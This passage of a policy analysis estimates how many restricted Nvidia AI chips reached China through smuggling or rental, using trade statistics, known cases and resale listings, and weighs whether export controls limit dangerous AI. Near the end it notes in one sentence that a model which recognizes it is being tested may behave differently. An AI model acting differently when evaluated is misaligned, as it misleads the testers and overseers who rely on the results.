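| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this method gives a median of 530,000 diverted chips and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the simplified version gives nearly the same range, so better evidence about individual cases would barely narrow it.

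### Subtracting located chips from shipped chips

Another method doesn't require a detection rate. It compares the number of chips a manufacturer shipped with the number that can be found. Nvidia did this for a single customer when it audited Megaspeed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, does it for the whole world by comparing chip production with the data centers and installed chips that companies report outside China.

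SemiAnalysis concluded in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That figure excludes chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each.

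The number of chips this implies depends on their type and on whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes servers and cooling. With those included, an H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts and a B200 roughly 2. The total would then be about 1.15 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, the total would be higher. SemiAnalysis sells access to the underlying data, so most outsiders can't check the result.

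Subtraction can also mislead because a small percentage error in a large total can exceed the number of chips diverted. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If analysts overlook 3 percent of the chips outside China because they are in warehouses, on ships or in unannounced data centers, they will find an apparent diversion of about that size even if nobody has smuggled any. The method works much better for a single customer, whose warehouses an auditor can visit.

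### A power check on the Bangkok buyer

Analysts can check whether a buyer could have used the chips it ordered by comparing the power they need with local data center capacity. Grunewald calculates that the servers OBON reportedly received in the Super Micro case would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

This can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate that the order was for about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s and the rest from the older H100 generation. Including servers and cooling, each older chip would need about 1.3 kilowatts and each B200 about 2 kilowatts, so 40,000 of each would need about 52 and 80 megawatts, or around 130 megawatts in total. If Thailand had 350 megawatts of capacity, one little-known company would have needed more than a third of it. Banks, phone companies and other customers were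 already using much of that capacity, and many older buildings can't cool racks of AI servers.

So OBON almost certainly wasn't running all these servers in Thailand. The check doesn't show that they went to China, since a buyer could also store servers or sell them to another country. The check works here because the order was huge compared with Thailand's small data center industry. The same order might have looked plausible in Malaysia, where the industry is much larger.

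### Comparing two countries' trade statistics

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $280,000 per server, the price in the Earthmade case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 11,000 servers containing 91,000 H100s.

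Smuggling could cause a gap in this direction because the exporter in Malaysia has to hide restricted chips, while the importer can declare them honestly, since selling them isn't illegal within China. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted servers falsely declared as electrical components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If they had reached China, Chinese customs might have recorded them as servers, but Malaysian statistics would not have. The shipment was worth less than half a percent of the $3.2 billion gap.

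Export and import figures can differ for harmless reasons. Countries often leave goods that only pass through a port out of their export figures, and import values usually include freight and insurance. The product codes also mix AI servers with ordinary computers. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and separate AI accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, so a comparison of servers alone misses chips that smugglers ship as cards.

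SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found a much bigger mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade records. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there, mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. If a company ships a Taiwanese server to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The mismatch shows that many servers take an indirect route, which is legal for ordinary servers. The factor of 75 is also less impressive than it sounds, because the ratio is large whenever direct trade is small.

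If China consistently records imports by country of origin, Juniewicz's comparison misses servers made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia. It would capture only servers that Chinese customs treats as Malaysian.

Prices help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian trade by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that, so many of the units must have been AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips.

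Some AI servers entered China legally in 2026. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have arrived since the US government began to allow those sales, and analysts have to subtract them before counting the rest as smuggled. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of diverted chips is reexport from the United States, which a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese figures would mostly miss.

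### Surveying the resale market

Sellers in China advertise restricted chips because they have little to fear from Chinese law. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for these chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

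CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, several brokers can advertise the same chips, and some may list chips they hope to buy once they have a customer. A year's imports can also differ from the stock on any one day. If chips took an average of three months to sell, a constant stock of 100,000 would mean sales of 400,000 a year.

Journalists have got closer to a count by interviewing sellers. Gregory Allen, an AI policy analyst, told a House committee that The Information had interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each network gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. If none of the networks sold to each other, their deals total at least $800 million, or about 16,000 H100s at the broker's price of $50,000 each.

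The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in about three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of its investigation, describes open advertisements on Chinese social media and pictures of servers with Super Micro, Dell and Asus logos. One distributor said there were no shortages. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. The three months coincided with the US restriction on the H20, which pushed Chinese buyers toward smuggled chips, so multiplying by four would not give a reliable annual figure.

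Epoch AI estimates a total from this kind of evidence by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. Multiplying the lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. To get a range of likely totals, it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the result. It also adds chips that buyers import without a reseller, since it thinks resellers handle about 82 percent of the trade.

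This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from this simulation and the one based on known cases, which gives a combined estimate of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a very high draw from one simulation is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates have mostly independent errors. Both rely partly on the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the combined range.

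### Working back from Chinese models

A finished model also gives clues about the chips behind it. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An analyst can convert this into chip-hours by assuming a speed per chip, but can't work out the number of chips without knowing how long training took. The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported could mean about 2,000 chips running for two months or 640 running for six.

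Even an exact count of the chips a company used wouldn't show whether anyone had broken the law. Nvidia could legally sell H800s, the chips DeepSeek used, to China until late 2023. A company might also have rented its chips abroad or bought Chinese ones. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China and whose training hardware was public, and found that only two had used Chinese chips. This shows how much Chinese developers depended on foreign chips, but not how they got them. This method also misses chips used only to run models or for smaller experiments.

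Inferring a developer's computing power from its model is more useful for deciding where to investigate than for counting diverted chips. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas after the release of Kimi K3. The model's strength suggested that its developer had more computing power than officials could account for, and renting chips overseas was a legal way to get it.

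### Why the estimates differ

CNAS's estimate for 2024 comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, place large orders and send some of the chips to China. The table lists this and the other main estimates.

| Source and date | Period covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
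| CNAS (2023) | 2023 | informed guess | hundreds of chips, perhaps low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | simulated smuggling routes | 140,000 chips; 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | about three months of 2025 | reporting on resellers | over $1 billion |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | through 2025 | known cases and resale market | 660,000 H100-equivalents; 290,000 to 1.6 million |
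| Juniewicz, September 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | trade statistics | about $3 billion through Malaysia |
| Patel and colleagues, November 2026 | up to November 2026 | production compared with installed chips | more than 1.5 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | 2026 | trade statistics | at least $11 billion |

Many of the differences come from what each estimate covers. The jump from a few thousand chips in 2023 to 140,000 in 2024 may be largely real, since Allen heard from industry sources that large-scale smuggling of H100s had begun by early 2024. Some of it may also reflect better information, because CNAS had little evidence in 2023.

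Estimates also depend on the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI compared its totals with a combination of CNAS's estimate for 2024 and a ChinaTalk analyst's for 2025. Epoch's count of chips was 23 percent higher, but its count of H100-equivalents was 47 percent higher because it assumed that smugglers had moved more of the newer, faster chips.

The agreement between these three groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method and some of its numbers for the resale market. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The trade statistics are a more independent check, and they are roughly compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, since Malaysia is only one route.

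### Where the same chips may count twice

Adding the estimates together would count some chips more than once. The same smuggled chip may appear in an indictment over its export from Malaysia, in China's import statistics, and in a broker's advertisement. Epoch AI keeps its counts of diverted and resold chips separate for this reason. It notes that some of the Super Micro servers in the Financial Times investigation could be the same ones that prosecutors later described. Several brokers within China can also resell the same chip, and each sale makes the market look larger.

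The Information recently reported that, according to two people who know her, a senior Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald says it is unclear how much of this overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases, which came to at least $4.6 billion. If that figure is nearly complete, about $2.9 billion worth of the chips must have come from elsewhere, even if Megaspeed sent every chip it bought to China. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, also interprets the gap as a sign that other intermediaries were involved. Some of them may already be in Epoch AI's list under other names.

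### Smuggled chips and rented chips

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI computing power. The smuggled share alone is smaller, because the total includes chips rented remotely in places such as Johor, which have not been diverted. Renting was generally legal until that month.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out rented chips, so combining the two estimates gives a rough split between smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production at the end of 2025. If smuggled and rented chips were 48 percent of the total, they would come to about 1.1 million. The table shows how many of those would be rented, depending on how many were smuggled.

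| Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | Rented (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled share | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI's low end) | 820,000 | 13% | 35% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI's median) | 450,000 | 29% | 19% |

At Epoch AI's high end of 1.6 million, smuggled chips alone would be well over half of the total, which doesn't fit Grunewald's figure. The calculation also mixes dates almost a year apart, so the table shows only how uncertain the split is. "Almost half" could mean mostly smuggling or mostly legal rentals. The split matters for policy because inspections and location checks address smuggling, while the new controls on data centers address renting.

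There is little direct evidence on renting. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be renting, but at 20 times the 450,000 in the table, it does little to narrow the estimate.

The two categories can also overlap. A company might rent out a chip in Malaysia to a Chinese customer in 2024 and ship it to China in 2025, and an analyst who adds the two categories together would count it twice. Chinese companies also rent smuggled chips inside China, and those chips belong in the smuggled total.

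In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and domestic production that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. This provides a rough check on the April report, which put smuggled chips at 3 percent of the world total and a third of China's. That implies China had about 9 percent of the world total. The two estimates are consistent, although Epoch AI produced both.

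### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful unknown to measure is the share of smuggling that investigators have found. They could estimate it by collecting the serial numbers of, say, 500 smuggled servers in China, from photographs or by buying some, and asking the manufacturers who first bought each one. If 125 traced back to known schemes, the detection rate would be about 25 percent, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. Dividing the 153,000 H100-equivalents from known cases by that rate would narrow the estimated total from between 190,000 and 1.5 million to between 530,000 and 730,000.

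The servers would have to be a representative sample, which is difficult to get because small traders advertise more openly than large buyers. Copied serial numbers, like those allegedly used on the dummy servers, could also cause tracing errors. But even a biased sample would be better than using a detection rate from tax evasion.

Random audits outside China would estimate diversion from the share of chips that inspectors can't find. If inspectors picked 1,000 chips at random from a complete list of a million in Southeast Asia and couldn't find 30, they could estimate that about 20,000 to 40,000 of the million were missing. CNAS has recommended making companies notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership, which would start such a list. It also favors location checks, partly because they would show how much smuggling there is.

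Trade statistics may also soon help show how the high-priced servers in China's import records get there. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. If the servers in China's records came from new deliveries to those countries, they should become much rarer within a few months. If they keep arriving, smugglers are probably shipping stockpiled servers or using another route.

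## Whether restricting chips restricts dangerous AI

The controls make people safer only if they leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have, and if that reduces the danger from AI. Even an exact count of diverted chips wouldn't show whether both conditions are met. The evidence for the first is fairly strong, but the second holds only for some dangers.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

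Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China.

Cottier and Bye started with satellite images of cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, 286 megawatts in total, and three of them showed signs of operating, such as moving fans. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the kinds of chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips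 and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total.

The 90 percent confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. The images show cooling units, not chips, so the estimate would be wrong if Huawei had left racks empty.

Chips constrain Huawei more than electricity does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the running buildings at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B200 needs about 0.8 kilowatts for the same amount of computing. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei can tolerate this inefficiency, but extra electricity doesn't make up for missing chips.

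A single site is also a poor measure of how much computing power a country's developers can use. Two other Chinese data centers may be slightly larger than Horinger, and a developer can spread work over several sites or rent chips abroad. Still, 7 percent is in the same range as the estimate given earlier that China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

### How many chips Huawei can make

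*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes a longer Epoch AI study projecting that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is the bottleneck in China's AI chip production, because leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's chip production by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source.

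| Ascend chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before BIS restricted exports in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

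The 910C depends on foreign memory, and a teardown of one also found processor silicon from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Horinger, a showpiece of Chinese hardware, therefore probably runs largely on parts made in Taiwan and South Korea.

Epoch AI also splits the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, which multiplies to a gap of roughly 200 times. By 2028, the memory factor should fall to 11 and the computing factor should rise to 9, for a gap of about 100 times. The memory control therefore matters most now, but the controls on lithography machines should matter more later because they keep the Chinese foundry SMIC from making faster chips.

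The shortage is less severe for running finished models, because memory bandwidth often limits their speed. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei's 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 and probably costs about half as much, so a buyer would get about the same bandwidth per dollar.

A chipmaker with a small fraction of Nvidia's output can also supply a lot of computing power. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But even 12 million would be enough for about 400 clusters, each equivalent to 29,000 H100s and able to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days.

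### From Nvidia to Chinese suppliers

Jensen Huang told The Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). By the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent, according to a report by the market research company IDC that Reuters obtained and other outlets repeated. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) says that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market, and three smaller Chinese companies together had 12 percent.

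IDC counted chips, which differ greatly in speed. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had included, or whether they included the restricted B200 and B300. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were as slow as the H20, they would equal about 100,000 H100s in computing power. If they were all B200s, they would equal 1.6 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal about 340,000 H100s at the average speed in Epoch AI's estimate. So Nvidia may have supplied less than a third as much computing power as Huawei, or more than four times as much.

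Few of the 678,000 chips can be newly licensed H200s, since Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 had arrived by November. The rest may be weaker chips that need no license, old stock, or, if IDC counted them, smuggled chips.

The comparison with 2025 is also a little unfair to Nvidia, because for part of that half-year it could still sell the H20 freely in China, and buyers had ordered huge numbers.

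*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) usefully distinguishes the whole market from its most demanding part. DeepSeek's experience fits this distinction. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports that DeepSeek now handles substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, then received about 138 tokens per second. These are good speeds for a commercial service, though DeepSeek chose the sample and had already processed and stored most of the input.

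Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has gone less well. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and returned to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's newly published code for running models also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has not allowed into China. DeepSeek may rent some abroad, or it may have added the support for other users.

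Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines one large claim on the other side, an announcement by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If those chips were Huawei 910Cs, their combined peak speed would equal that of 38,000 H100s, which is plenty for such a model. It is less clear whether Huawei's software could keep so many chips busy for weeks.

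### What the controls caused, and what Beijing caused

The table separates the effects of American and allied controls from other causes of China's shortage.

| Limit on China's computing power | What the controls contribute | What else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Few of Nvidia's fastest chips | BIS refuses most sales | smuggling and renting make up part of the loss |
| Too little HBM | export control since December 2024 | Chinese HBM was already about two generations behind |
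| Slow Chinese processors | no EUV machines, limits on others | low yields, less experienced manufacturers |
| Few H200s since December 2025 | tariff, testing and license conditions | Beijing's own import approvals |
| Immature software | little, and they may speed up its improvement | Nvidia's long head start |

The fourth row is the clearest case of Beijing limiting China's supply. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow. BIS had approved about 879,000 chips by May. If most were H200s, the roughly 840,000 that had not arrived by November would be worth almost as much as Huawei's output for 2026. Some may still arrive, and the US conditions may have deterred some buyers. But Washington approved these sales, so China's lack of these chips is weak evidence that US controls work.

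China's policy of replacing foreign chips is partly a reaction to the controls, which makes the two hard to separate. China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and its 2015 industrial plan set targets for domestic suppliers. The controls made the policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to cooperate with it.

Without export controls, China might have bought about 6 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026, nearly seven times what Huawei will make. This rough estimate assumes that China and Hong Kong would have taken the same share of Nvidia's output as they did of its revenue in the year to January 2022, about 26 percent. It is probably too high, because that revenue included gaming hardware and goods for reexport, and Beijing might have limited purchases anyway. But even a third of it would be more than double Huawei's production. The controls have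 very likely deprived China of a great deal of computing power, even allowing for smuggled and rented chips.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

If computing power determined capability, Chinese models should be well behind American ones. They are behind, but by months.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
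| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | best closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | top American and Chinese models | 2.7 percent |

The first row uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and has ranked an American model first since 2023. The second row comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used its own set of benchmarks. The third row, also from Epoch AI, suggests that the gap between the US and China may have narrowed in 2026, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

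Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. If the best score on a test rises by 0.4 percent a month, a lead of 2.7 percent equals nearly seven months of progress.

Lags in months are also hard to measure because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* If the best American model scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in October, the Chinese model is nine months behind the first American model and three months behind the second. A line drawn between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of six months. scaling01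 prefers this kind of smoothing, fitted to many models.

None of these measurements shows how much of the gap the controls caused, because American developers also have more money, better software and an earlier start.

### Why computing power is a useful indicator

Computing power is still one of the few things that outsiders can measure before a model exists. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly found that a language model gets better at predicting text, in a fairly regular way, as its developer uses more computing power to train it. Better prediction generally comes with better reasoning and programming, although nobody can reliably forecast when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

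Large clusters are also hard to hide, as the estimate for Horinger shows, but satellites cannot detect a new training method.

After a model is trained, the number of chips available determines how many copies of it can run at once, and thousands of copies searching for software flaws are more dangerous than one. This is a good reason to limit a country's access to chips even if it already has capable models.

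### How efficiency gains erode a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the number of operations needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The rate may have changed since then, and they measured text prediction, not dangerous abilities.

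To see what this does to a fixed limit, take a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in January 2025, when BIS chose that number for its control on model weights. A data center with 757 H100s is just under the current threshold for serving Chinese companies. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 40 percent utilization, training would take:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (757 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 330 million seconds, or 10.5 years

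Nobody would start a run that takes 10.5 years. But if the required operations halve every *h* months, a run started *t* months later would take 10.5 years ÷ 2<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>.

| Date | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 10.5 years |
| January 2026 | 5.8 years | 3.7 years | 2 years |
| January 2027 | 3.2 years | 16 months | 4.5 months |
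| January 2028 | 21 months | 5.5 months | 26 days |
| January 2029 | 12 months | 2 months | 5 days |

At the middle rate, a job that now takes more than a decade would take two months on the same chips within four years. To offset this, BIS would have to cut its threshold by about 65 percent a year, from 757 H100s to 268 after one year and 95 after two, and it would soon be reviewing customers that rent a few servers.

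Discoveries that make AI more efficient also benefit American developers, who have more chips to apply them to, so these discoveries need not shrink the American lead. But a fixed threshold can keep a particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus, out of reach for only a few years.

The same rate gives a rough test of how closely capability follows computing power. With a fourteenth of the chips and no other difference, a Chinese developer would trail by about 30 months, the time it takes at the middle rate for methods to become 14 times as efficient. The measured gap is seven or eight months, which corresponds to only a twofold difference in computing power.

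Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing sites instead of training runs, since developers don't have to use a whole data center for one model. Many current models also predate the newest American clusters. Chinese developers also benefit from rented and smuggled chips, distillation, and published research. Some of these advantages may not last. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely.

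### Dangerous uses that need few chips

Some military AI is small because it has to fit inside a weapon. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small computer meant for robots, in a Russian attack drone that can choose its own targets. These modules are too slow to fall under 3A090. Limits on data center chips would do little against this kind of drone, though sanctions on Russia cover the module.

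Some powerful scientific models are small too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in about eleven days on hardware with the combined peak speed of roughly eight H100s. AlphaFold is mostly useful for medicine and basic biology, but it shows that a major advance in biology doesn't require a huge cluster, and a harmful biological model might not require one either.

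Publishing a model's weights spreads abilities that took a large computing cluster to develop. A model with 3 trillion parameters at 8 bits each would fit in the memory of 22 H200s, which is fewer than three standard eight-GPU servers hold. If open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, anyone who can get three of these servers can run a model about as capable as the best closed model of four months earlier.

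The controls may even have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. DW describes them responding to the chip limits with dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. A developer that can't serve millions of customers has a reason to let others run its models on their own chips. But publishing also attracts users and attention for companies with plenty of chips, so the controls are probably only part of the explanation.

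### Tighter controls

Supporters of tighter controls can argue that this is the worst time to relax them, because Huawei is running out of foreign memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's forecast supports this, since three million H200s would equal about three years of Huawei's output at the rate it forecasts for 2028. Companies had applied to export 3.4 million chips to China.

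A lead of a few months could also become more valuable if AI does a growing share of AI research, because the developer with the most chips could run the most experiments and pull further ahead. On this view, the controls are meant to slow the development of the most capable systems, so it matters little that they can't stop drones or small biological models.

One objection is that chip limits give China's best engineers a reason to fix Huawei's software. Epoch AI describes how this could happen, with AI developers pushing Ascend chips to their limits, finding faults, and helping Huawei improve both the software and the next generation of chips. The process is still at an early stage, and Chinese developers choose Nvidia when they can. But it would be hard to reverse, because Huawei would keep what it had learned even if the controls were later relaxed.

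Supporters can reply that better software doesn't produce memory or lithography machines. That holds through 2028 on Epoch AI's forecast, and it suggests tightening controls first on components that Huawei can't replace, because refusing a sale of one does more damage than refusing a sale of chips that Huawei can partly replace. Smuggling is the weakness of the controls, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply in 2028, an implausible $40 billion worth, its output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

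### Selling to keep China dependent

Huang and others who favor sales argue that American companies should keep China using American technology. Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research, and Huang puts the Chinese market at $50 billion. China's dependence could also help the United States in a crisis, because the United States could cut off a country that had never built an alternative.

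There is some evidence for this worry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips that already run popular models and are starting to train them, and suggests that AI development could come to center on China. TechNode reports that Huawei Cloud has also begun offering Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers.

The main difficulty with using chip sales to keep China dependent is that Beijing has to accept the dependence. It now restricts chip purchases that Washington allows, and Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as soon as they expected a ban. If China knows that the United States wants leverage, it will keep developing substitutes.

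Nvidia's sales also seem unlikely to replace Huawei's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei can't meet demand even in China. While that lasts, an Nvidia H200 sold there mostly adds to China's computing power, because Huawei still sells every chip it makes. The best counterargument is that who Huawei's customers are matters more than how many it has. If the leading developers trained on H200s, Huawei would lose the customers whose criticism helps it most, even if it still sold every chip.

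Future sales could test the argument for selling. It would become much stronger if Huawei had unsold chips after a large delivery of H200s, or if leading developers stopped working on Ascend software. Too few H200s have been delivered so far to tell.

### Testing the models themselves

A third approach is to measure what models can do. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined its ability to attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at this than the latest leading models, which a count of Moonshot's chips could not have shown.

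Direct tests also catch dangerous models that would be missed by measuring computing power, such as a small model that is unusually good at biology. They apply however the model got its abilities, whether from rented chips, better methods or another company's outputs. Regulators could also use them to exempt harmless projects that would otherwise need a license just because they use many chips.

However, testing happens after the developer has trained the model, and neither government had authority to stop Moonshot from publishing its model. A Chinese military laboratory wouldn't submit its models for testing. A poor result can also mislead, because users may later get more out of a model with additional training or better tools, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Testing therefore can't replace a control on chips, which works before the model exists and without the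 developer's consent.

Testing models for dangerous abilities could make a control based on training operations more accurate. Each year, testers could find the smallest open-weight model that passes a test of a dangerous ability, such as writing a working attack on common software. They could then estimate its training operations from its size and the amount of training data, where the developer reports it. If the estimate fell from 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in a year, officials would know how fast their threshold was losing its effect on that ability, and could decide whether lowering it was still worth the burden on ordinary customers.
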